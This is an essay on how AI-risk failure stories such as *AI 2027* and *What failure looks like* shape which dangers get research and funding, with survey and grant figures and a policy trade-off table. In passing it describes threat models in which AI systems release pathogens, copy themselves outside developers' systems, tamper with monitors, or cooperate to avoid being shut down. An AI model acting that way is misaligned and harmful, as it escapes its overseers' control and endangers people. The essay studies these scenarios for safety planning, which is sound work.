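But a smaller harm can also make a larger one more likely. Suppose a war over AI directly destroys 1% of the future's value and raises the chance of losing everything from 10% to 15%. The expected value of the future then falls from 90% to about 84%, and most of that fall comes from the higher chance of total loss. A near miss that served as a warning could lower that chance.

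Some of the neglected harms are also irreversible. A dictator whose AI soldiers never refuse an order might stay in power for a very long time. Eli Tyre, commenting on *What failure looks like*, observed that if people lose their influence, it matters a great deal whether the AI systems are suffering or enjoying themselves.

Christiano's own estimate also only partly supports this defence. He told AXRP that misalignment was one of the worst problems, but that it accounted for a minority of humanity's total failure to live up to its potential.

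### Leaving the rest to others

Other people already studied terrorism, dictatorship and regulation, and a writer who understands how training goes wrong may contribute more by explaining that than by guessing how a government ministry works.

The UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2023) left out government interventions so that officials could test new policies against the futures it described. If a scenario already included a successful new law, officials couldn't use it to see what difference the law would make. The Government Office for Science's later *AI Scenarios 2030* omits only British policy, for the same reason.

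This works because officials know what is missing and are responsible for adding it. Someone reading a failure story on a forum doesn't have that responsibility and may not notice the gap. Adding the missing policy can also be harder than it looks. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) argues that many proposals fail when somebody tries to write a plausible story in which they make the world better.

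Some dangers also span more than one specialty. In *Catastrophe through Chaos*, several dangers become serious at once, so an expert on any one of them would describe only part of the problem. And the defence holds only if enough people actually did the other work.

### Recipes and accusations

Real terrorists might learn something from a detailed story about a terrorist. If the story were about a coup, readers might take it as an accusation that a real company or government was planning one. Kokotajlo and his co-authors had a similar concern, so they invented a company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out an existing one.

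The worry about giving instructions justifies leaving out technical detail, but a story can include a terrorist without that detail. Hendrycks and colleagues described an extremist group making a virus and didn't explain how to make one. The AI in Clymer's story releases engineered pathogens, and so do the AIs in one ending of *AI 2027*. If it is safe to describe an AI using these weapons, it should be about as safe to describe a person using them.

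Writers can address most of the other worry by inventing names. Kastner's ambitious chief executive runs a fictional company, OpenBrain, and Nathan Reeves, who surrounds the White House with robots, is also fictional.

Fictional companies can distort a story, though. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), Max Harms argues that the scenario lumps too much into the fictional company OpenBrain. (Harms was writing for himself, not for MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares work.) The real companies differed from one another and were nearly level, whereas OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind. Harms considered this gap very wrong, because close competition is a large part of the danger. The scenario could have kept the close race without accusing any real company by inventing several companies.

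### Why every story leaves out most of the future

Even a writer with none of these reasons would have to leave out almost everything, because each specific event added to a story makes it less likely to come true. If a story has a 10% chance of coming true, adding a coup that would occur in one in five of those futures lowers the chance to 2%.

Harms applies this to *AI 2027*, which he calls "unrealistically smooth". The real world has wars, terrorist attacks, sudden tariffs and chief executives who turn out to be criminals. Adding a few such events would make the scenario realistically strange, but the particular events added probably wouldn't happen.

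Suppose there are ten possible surprises, each with a 20% chance of happening and none affecting the others.

| What happens | Chance |
|---|---|
| None of the ten surprises | 10.7% |
| One particular surprise and no others | 2.7% |
| At least one surprise | 89.3% |

A story with no surprises is four times as likely as a story with only one particular surprise, so a forecaster who wants the single most likely story should leave out all ten. But nine in ten futures contain at least one surprise, so readers should still expect something to go differently.

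However, leaving out surprises tends to make a story move too fast, because, as Harms notes, surprises can slow AI down more than they can speed it up. A hardware breakthrough might bring the crisis forward somewhat, but firm regulation or the collapse of civilisation could delay it for years. In Harms's reading, people lose control at the end of 2027 in the single most likely story, while the midpoint of the whole range of possibilities is around 2030 or 2031.

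Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Resources for Part II* that many different series of events lead to the same outcome. If so, a writer can leave out anything that would change only the events along the way, such as a different company or month. An effective government or a partial recovery would change the outcome, so a writer who leaves those out needs a separate argument that they wouldn't happen or wouldn't be enough.

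### The same gap in ten stories

The table also shows why a good reason to leave surprises out of one story may not justify leaving them out of a whole collection. If ten writers all tell the smooth story, together they cover 10.7% of possible futures, the same as one writer would. If each instead adds a different surprise, each story is a worse forecast, at only 2.7% likely, but together they cover 26.8%, so someone who reads all ten is better prepared.

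The ten stories vary in plot, and several include active governments. But none centres on a person who succeeds in seizing power with obedient AI, and none gives much attention to harm to an AI. One story can't include everything, but that doesn't explain why the same things are missing from all ten.

Nobody planned the ten stories as a set, so it is hard to blame any one author for the omissions. Organisations that plan a set of scenarios together can avoid such gaps. GO-Science combined six major uncertainties to get five contrasting futures. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* also has five scenarios, each with two endings. In one of them, AI runs into technical limits and Europe benefits by building on open-source models. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, recommends judging every strategy against several plausible futures,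 because neither AI experts nor forecasting methods can reliably predict which one will happen.

Authors can invite others to fill the gaps, as Kokotajlo and his co-authors did by offering prizes of $2,500 per scenario on the *AI 2027* website. But one of the website's three examples of qualifying work was Clymer's, another AI takeover story, so a prize for quality doesn't necessarily produce variety. A prize for the best story about a coup or a partial recovery might produce more of it.

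### Should writers give up tales of doom?

Tobias Baumann suggested a more drastic answer in a 2019 comment on *What failure looks like*: "maybe it would be best to dispense with tales of doom altogether". He agreed that the stereotyped takeover was unlikely, but he did not see why Christiano's alternative should get worse with advanced AI. He argued that people and organisations already chase whatever is easy to measure, and that companies already seek influence, though others can usually keep them in check to some degree. He saw these as old problems that AI might make better or worse, and admitted that this made for a less appealing tale of doom.

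Christiano answered the technical point by saying that much of machine learning consists of trying many things and repeating what works, which favours goals that are easy to measure. He agreed that this was not a necessary feature of AI and said he was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong. He did not respond to the suggestion about tales of doom.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* later made a similar complaint, criticising Yudkowsky and Soares for offering vague theory, parables and a long story about Sable where readers would expect evidence. The criticism is fair when a story is used as proof, but stories can also serve other purposes.

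One reason to leave things out is to make a claim specific enough to check, which a general warning that AI might be dangerous is not. Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, from August 2021, got many things wrong, but more than a year before ChatGPT appeared it predicted sweeping controls on AI chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project published a comparison of *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 with what had happened.

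Richard Ngo returned to *What failure looks like* for examples of AI systems that seek influence and found that the passages he remembered as concrete were vague. They left out what the systems would be doing, whether the systems would need to control armies, and how well they would have to cooperate to stop people from shutting them down one at a time. He became less confident in the scenario as a result.

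Baumann's own list of neglected dangers would benefit from the same scrutiny. One danger on it is that AI systems or people stop cooperating and everyone ends up worse off. That is hard to guard against until somebody describes who stops cooperating, what they hope to gain and what the others do next.

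## Did research time and money follow the stories?

If nobody has described a danger in detail, researchers may not study it and funders may not pay for the work. But a gap in research on misuse and power grabs could also mean that researchers considered these risks and judged them unlikely, in which case there was little need to write stories about them or fund work on them.

### What researchers believed in 2020

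In August 2020 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Martin's misuse report evidently starts from this survey, although Martin dates it to 2019.

Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimate how likely each of five scenarios was to be the cause. Three involved misaligned AI: "Superintelligence" (a sudden takeover like the one in Bostrom's book) and the two halves of Christiano's *What failure looks like*. The other two were war and misuse, and respondents could also choose "other".

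The medians below come from the survey team's own summary, and the means from a separate summary of the full results.

| Cause of the catastrophe | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | 10–12.5% | 16% |
| *What failure looks like*, first half | 10–12.5% | 18% |
| *What failure looks like*, second half | 10–12.5% | 16% |
| All three misaligned-AI scenarios | 50% | 49% |
| War and misuse | 10–12.5% each | 26% together |
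| Other | 20% | 25% |

The median for the three misaligned-AI scenarios together is much higher than the sum of their separate medians. This can happen when people disagree. If three researchers each give 80% to a different scenario and 10% to each of the other two, every scenario has a median of 10%, although each researcher's total is 100%.

These researchers disagreed. For every scenario, at least one of them gave a probability of 70% or more, while 64% of them gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios.

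On average, researchers assigned about half of the probability to misaligned AI, about a quarter to people who fight wars or misuse AI, and the last quarter to "other". Some respondents described their "other" scenarios. Most of these had no public write-up, though at least a few were variations on the first three.

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett remarked that by 2020 "Superintelligence" had received far more scrutiny than the other scenarios, even though respondents thought it about equally likely. But Christiano's two scenarios were among the less scrutinized, so the remark doesn't show that the field had neglected misuse in particular. Most respondents (69%) had also lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since they entered the field.

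The survey covered only existential catastrophes, not near misses or smaller lasting harms. It had no separate category for power grabs. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post about the results, counts a dictatorship that entrenches itself with AI as misuse. It also reports that the median respondent put the overall chance of an AI catastrophe at about 10%. Someone who held both median views would have put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI at about 5%.

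A more recent and much broader survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over the next five years. The experts answered in three rounds and could change their answers after reading one another's anonymous reasons. The five risks they rated most severe were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, centralised power, and false information. Even assuming that governments and companies took practical precautions, the experts put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for five risks, including centralised power as well as weapons and cyberattacks.

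These figures can't be compared with the 2020 figures to show a trend, because a loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe. Misaligned AI is also spread across several categories, and "dangerous capabilities" covers misuse and accidents as well. But neither survey gives much support to the view that experts considered human misuse of AI a minor concern.

Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare, one of the 24 risks, out of their main chart because their scale for measuring harm didn't suit it, not because of anyone's considered opinion about the subject. The scale covered ten areas, such as deaths and financial loss, but not harm to an AI. The researchers told the experts to adapt the column for human and civil rights, which the experts found difficult.

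### From a story to a budget

A failure story can direct research because it contains a threat model. After reading Clymer's story, for example, researchers could look for hidden aims in models, build monitors that a model can't tamper with, and improve the security that keeps a model from copying itself outside its developer's systems. These can be written up as projects that funders pay for and courses train more people to do.

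Kastner's story about the chief executive suggests different projects, such as overseeing a company's own leaders. A funder who knew only Clymer's story might never see a reason to pay for such projects.

Stories shaped some research tools. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett took three of their five scenarios from a book and a forum post, so Bostrom and Christiano helped decide which possibilities researchers put numbers on. Tice and colleagues later drew some of their test questions from *AI 2027*. These examples provide little evidence about how funders divided their money.

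Forethought's fundraising page, *Donate*, comes closer. It says that most work so far has gone into reducing misalignment, "in part because of foundational work to make the case for this area". It names Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Christiano among the people whose early work was crucial, and all three wrote stories on the list of ten. But they also wrote a great deal of plain argument, and Forethought doesn't separate the effect of the stories from that of the arguments.

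Several of the storytellers have also been close to the money itself. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated guide to who pays for AI safety, makes it possible to trace some of the connections:

- Karnofsky's Open Philanthropy has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving and is by far the largest funder in the field.
- Critch sits on the two-person board of the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds. The fund recommended about $63 million in its main round for 2026, although part-time recommenders, not the board, choose the grants.
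- Yudkowsky, Soares and Scott Alexander are among the 15 evaluators for Lightcone Commons, a new joint fund that expects to give away about $45 million in its first round.

With connections like these, a story could influence funding without reaching a committee of strangers, but the connections also make that influence harder to isolate. Someone who believes that misaligned AI is the main danger will probably both write stories about it and recommend grants to prevent it, and would recommend the same grants even if they had never written fiction.

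### Where people and money had gone by 2026

Coefficient Giving's spending is the best evidence of where the money went. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and had passed $150 million by September 2026. In 2025 it spent more than five times as much on AI safety as on biosecurity, but both budgets were growing very fast.

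Headcounts are rougher. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a guide for people choosing careers, estimates that about 1,000 people do research on AI alignment and control. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that there are about 600 full-time posts in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. One reader warned that the second figure is too high for anyone interested only in advanced AI, because it includes 25 posts at the reader's own centre, of which perhaps a quarter focus on advanced AI. Another noticed that every revision had raised the figures for earlier years, and suspected that the technical count was still too low by a third to a half, which would put the true number close to 1,000.

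The table sets these estimates beside the figures for other subjects. A dash means that there is no estimate.

| Subject | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | about 1,000 | a large but unstated share of the $1 billion a year, including one grant of $160 million |
| Misuse | – | over $150 million for biosecurity from the largest funder in the first nine months of 2026 |
| Power grabs | a few dozen | one public grant round of $4 million by September 2025, plus private money |
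| Government policy | up to 500, with other non-technical work | typical grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year |
| Incident response | – | a prize of $5 million to $20 million for inspections between AI companies |
| AI welfare | a few dozen in early 2024 | little dedicated funding in early 2024, more since |

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. A year earlier, 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* could cite only one public grant round on AI-enabled power concentration, and the Resolution grant is 40 times as large. Few people who worked on power concentration did so full time.

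The row for misuse leaves out most of the work, because biologists, doctors and health officials have their own reasons to prevent pandemics. 80,000 Hours estimates that the world spends up to $10 billion a year on preventing the worst pandemics, compared with about $1 billion on alignment and control. The defence that story writers could leave some dangers to other people is therefore strong for pandemics but weak for power grabs, since 80,000 Hours found that many people work against ordinary concentrations of power but very few work on the extreme kind that AI might allow.

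Money for policy is easier to find. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* invited projects on policy, law and international coordination. Manifund's guide describes Astralis, a foundation that focuses on AI governance in Europe and cooperation with Asia, and that planned to raise about $100 million in 2026.

In early 2024, 80,000 Hours' *Understanding the moral status of digital minds* put the number of people working on the most important questions in AI welfare at perhaps a few dozen. Digital Minds Newsletter's *Digital minds in 2025* describes 2025 as the year when more researchers began to take the subject seriously. By late 2026, the Swiss non-profit Macroscopic, a funder in Manifund's guide, listed AI welfare as one of its three AI subjects. Macroscopic planned to give up to $100 million that year, but this also had to cover animal welfare and democracy.

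Counting papers would be a useful check on this, since a subject can have few dedicated staff and still attract many academics. The closest thing to such a count is a review by Slattery and colleagues, which Saeri and colleagues built on. The review covered 74 published lists of AI risks and found 1,725 entries, most of which fitted into 24 types. The lists clearly cover much more than takeover, but a risk that appears on many of them may still have nobody working on it.

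### Did the omissions predict the neglect?

If the stories had set the priorities, researchers and funders would have supported the subjects the stories emphasized and neglected every subject they left out. Misaligned AI fits this prediction, as do power grabs and AI welfare, which had very few researchers and very little funding until recently.

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the coups report, argued when he announced it in 2025 that AI-enabled coups were comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected. Headcounts support his claim about neglect, since perhaps 20 to 50 times as many people work on alignment as on this risk. Importance is a matter of judgement, but in the 2020 survey the ratio of misaligned AI to all kinds of war and misuse was only about two to one.

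Misuse is an exception, because funders and companies have put a lot into preventing it even though people who misuse AI drive the plot of at most one of the four stories in the first table. In his Windows on Theory essay, Barak points out that the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which set out the dangers each company will prepare for, cover catastrophic misuse. This usually means cyberattacks and biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. The companies' joint research fund has also paid for work on misuse. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes more than $5 million in grants for 11 projects, following calls for proposals that included biosecurity and cybersecurity. One of the projects uses AI to detect dangerous proteins. The OpenAI Foundation, a new funder that may give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, lists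 biological and cyber defence among its four AI safety priorities.

People who think money followed the stories could reply that companies don't base their priorities on forum posts. A company has to worry about customers, courts and governments, and it is fairly easy to test whether a model helps a beginner with a dangerous experiment. Biosecurity also had support before most of the stories existed, and 80,000 Hours first wrote about catastrophic pandemics in 2014. In at least three of the ten stories, the AIs attack people with diseases, so a reader who feared only AI takeover would still have a reason to pay for better air filters.

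These replies weaken the counterexample but don't remove it. They imply that the stories influenced one community while other forces guided companies and health agencies, which is a much smaller claim than that the stories set the priorities.

Research time and money don't seem to have followed the stories into incident response. Near misses and corrected mistakes drive the plot in three of the four stories, yet *Project Tailwind*, Coefficient Giving's call for people to start new AI safety organisations, points out that until recently AI had nothing like aviation's incident investigators or medicine's disease surveillance. In Christiano's 2021 story, regulators and auditors catch one failure after another, but few readers seem to have concluded that the world needed better accident reports, perhaps because the corrections in the story don't save anyone.

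Government policy could be evidence for or against the idea that research time and money followed the stories. States appear in most of the stories but seldom do much good in them. Fewer people work on policy than on technical research, but many more work on policy than on power grabs.

Three of the six subjects fit, two don't, and one is unclear. That is enough to rule out the claim that a subject's place in the stories decides its funding. Stories may still make some difference among people who read them, but six subjects are too few to distinguish a weak influence from none.

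The order of events suggests that a new subject can gain ground without a famous story. The coups report came out in April 2025 and is mostly analysis, though it contains short scenarios such as the one about Nathan Reeves and his robots. Forethought says that 80,000 Hours named its research as one of the main influences on a new ranking of the world's problems, which puts extreme power concentration second. The claim comes from a fundraising page, where Forethought has a motive to claim influence, so the size of its part is uncertain. The $4 million grant round was under way by September. Kastner's story, the best-known one about a company head who takes over, appeared in October, after all of this.

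### Funders, tractability and training

Three other explanations could account for much of the pattern, and none of them requires anybody to have read the stories.

Funders' own views may matter most, because there are so few funders. Manifund's guide lists 13, which together gave away roughly $566 million in 2025, about 72% of it from Coefficient Giving. That share should fall to a little over half in 2026 as others expand. These totals count some money twice, when one funder gives to another. Within each funder, a small staff makes the choices. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post recruiting for Coefficient Giving, says that most of the available capital depends on a tiny number of advisers, and that a newcomer could direct over $30 million in the first year. Coefficient Giving also finds most of its grants through its own research, so a subject its staff don't think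 about is unlikely to reach them through an application.

Within AI safety, the funder Macroscopic prioritizes misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between advanced AI systems. The ten stories give very little space to misuse or AI welfare. If a handful of other large donors had shared Macroscopic's interests, the table above would look quite different, regardless of what writers had been posting on LessWrong.

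The head of Coefficient Giving's AI safety and biosecurity grants doesn't mention stories when explaining its growth, citing instead rapid technical progress, AI companies' revenue, personal experience of using AI, and the prospect that new donors will soon arrive. These are reasons to spend more and sooner, but they don't explain why so much more money goes to work on alignment than to work on power grabs.

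One possible explanation is tractability, or how much progress a person could expect to make. *AI safety landscape and strategic gap* sets aside AI-enabled coups and digital sentience because "there is no visible path to solving these problems before transformative AI", though it also says that their importance is hard to weigh. 80,000 Hours ranks power concentration very high but advises most people only to keep it in mind, because there are few jobs and no project it would confidently send many people to. It also worries that publicising ways to seize power could give somebody ideas, and that stricter government oversight of companies might make it easier for officials to seize power themselves.

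This is a serious reason for caution, but tractability partly depends on how much work people have already done. In 2015 the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about AI takeover to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and only a few dozen people worked on alignment. New alignment researchers have experiments to join today because those people went ahead without a visible path. There is now a list of possible projects on power concentration, including audits for secret loyalties and better contracts between AI companies and governments. Since a shortage of staff can itself make the subject look less tractable, it would be odd to treat that shortage as a reason not to hire anyone.

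The third explanation is researchers' training. In the 2020 survey, people who worked in policy were somewhat more worried about war and misuse, while technical researchers were more worried about AI that optimises for the wrong thing. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* puts the difference at roughly 10% against 15%, which is small in absolute terms, though the higher figure is one and a half times the lower.

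80,000 Hours describes how Neel Nanda studied mathematics, expected to go into finance, and now leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies how AI models work inside. His skills suited that job far better than drafting rules for military command. Coefficient Giving recently gave $10 million towards an institute where the prize-winning mathematician Jacob Tsimerman will encourage other top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation. A field that recruits this way will do a lot of mathematics, even if everyone in it believes coups are just as dangerous.

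The influence could also run in reverse, since somebody who already fears war will be drawn to policy. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these two directions. Better evidence would come from following the same people over several years, or from asking grantmakers, before and after they read a particular story, how they would divide a fixed sum.

Of the three explanations, funders' views seem to best account for where the money went, because one organisation supplied most of it. Researchers' training and the tractability of the problems explain more about how researchers spent their time. Stories may have contributed to all three by making some dangers easier to picture, but they were probably not the largest influence.

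### Restricting access or spreading it

Lopsided priorities can do harm even if every project is good, because protecting against one danger sometimes increases another. Barak thinks the clearest example is the choice between control and distribution. People who fear terrorists or runaway AI want to limit the best models, and knowledge of how to build them, to a few trusted groups, while people who fear a power grab want strong AI to be widely available and companies and governments to be open about how they use it.

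Suppose a government limits the most capable models to a few approved companies and agencies. Careless developers drop out and competition eases, so an AI takeover becomes less likely. But the approved companies and agencies now have abilities that nobody else can match. The numbers here are invented, on the assumption that the two disasters are equally bad and cannot both happen.

| | Without the restriction | With the restriction |
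|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 10% | 8% |
| Power grab | 4% | 7% |
| Either one | 14% | 15% |

In the table, the restriction cuts the risk of AI takeover by a fifth but raises the total of both risks by a point. Two people could agree on every number and still disagree about the policy, with one supporting it because they count only takeover and the other opposing it because they count both risks.

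The answer also depends on how bad a power grab would be. The restriction's benefits and harms balance if a power grab is two thirds as bad as an AI takeover. If it is only a tenth as bad, as one of Davidson's readers supposed for the sake of argument, the restriction is clearly worthwhile. That reader suggested that a human takeover might in that case be good news, since it could end the race that makes AI takeover likely. Lukas Finnveden replied that a coup attempt would also give a misaligned AI an excellent opportunity to seize power. Davidson has argued that rule by one person could be worse than rule by AI, and on that view the restriction looks worse than in the table.

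Counting one missing danger doesn't guarantee the right answer either. Suppose the same restriction also cuts the risk of catastrophic misuse from 3% to 1%. The total risk then falls from 17% to 16%, and the restriction looks good again.

In cybersecurity, Barak would put at least as much effort into getting strong AI to defenders as into keeping it from attackers. For biological weapons, he accepts restrictions on what models will answer, but only to buy time. Freely available models keep improving, so protection must eventually come from vaccines, early detection and checks on DNA orders.

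He also thinks companies can offer a model widely and still deter people from misusing it. For example, a North Korean intelligence officer may as well try to use an American model if the worst that can happen is a refusal, but trying is much less attractive if it might expose the whole operation. AI monitors could watch for misuse, under strict limits on what they report and how long anyone keeps the data.

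Barak wants restrictions to be narrow and aimed at specific, measurable risks. Some measures avoid the trade-off, and 80,000 Hours gives the example of audits for hidden aims. If these audits cut the risk of AI takeover from 10% to 9% and the risk of a power grab from 4% to 3%, they would be worth having whichever risk someone worried about.
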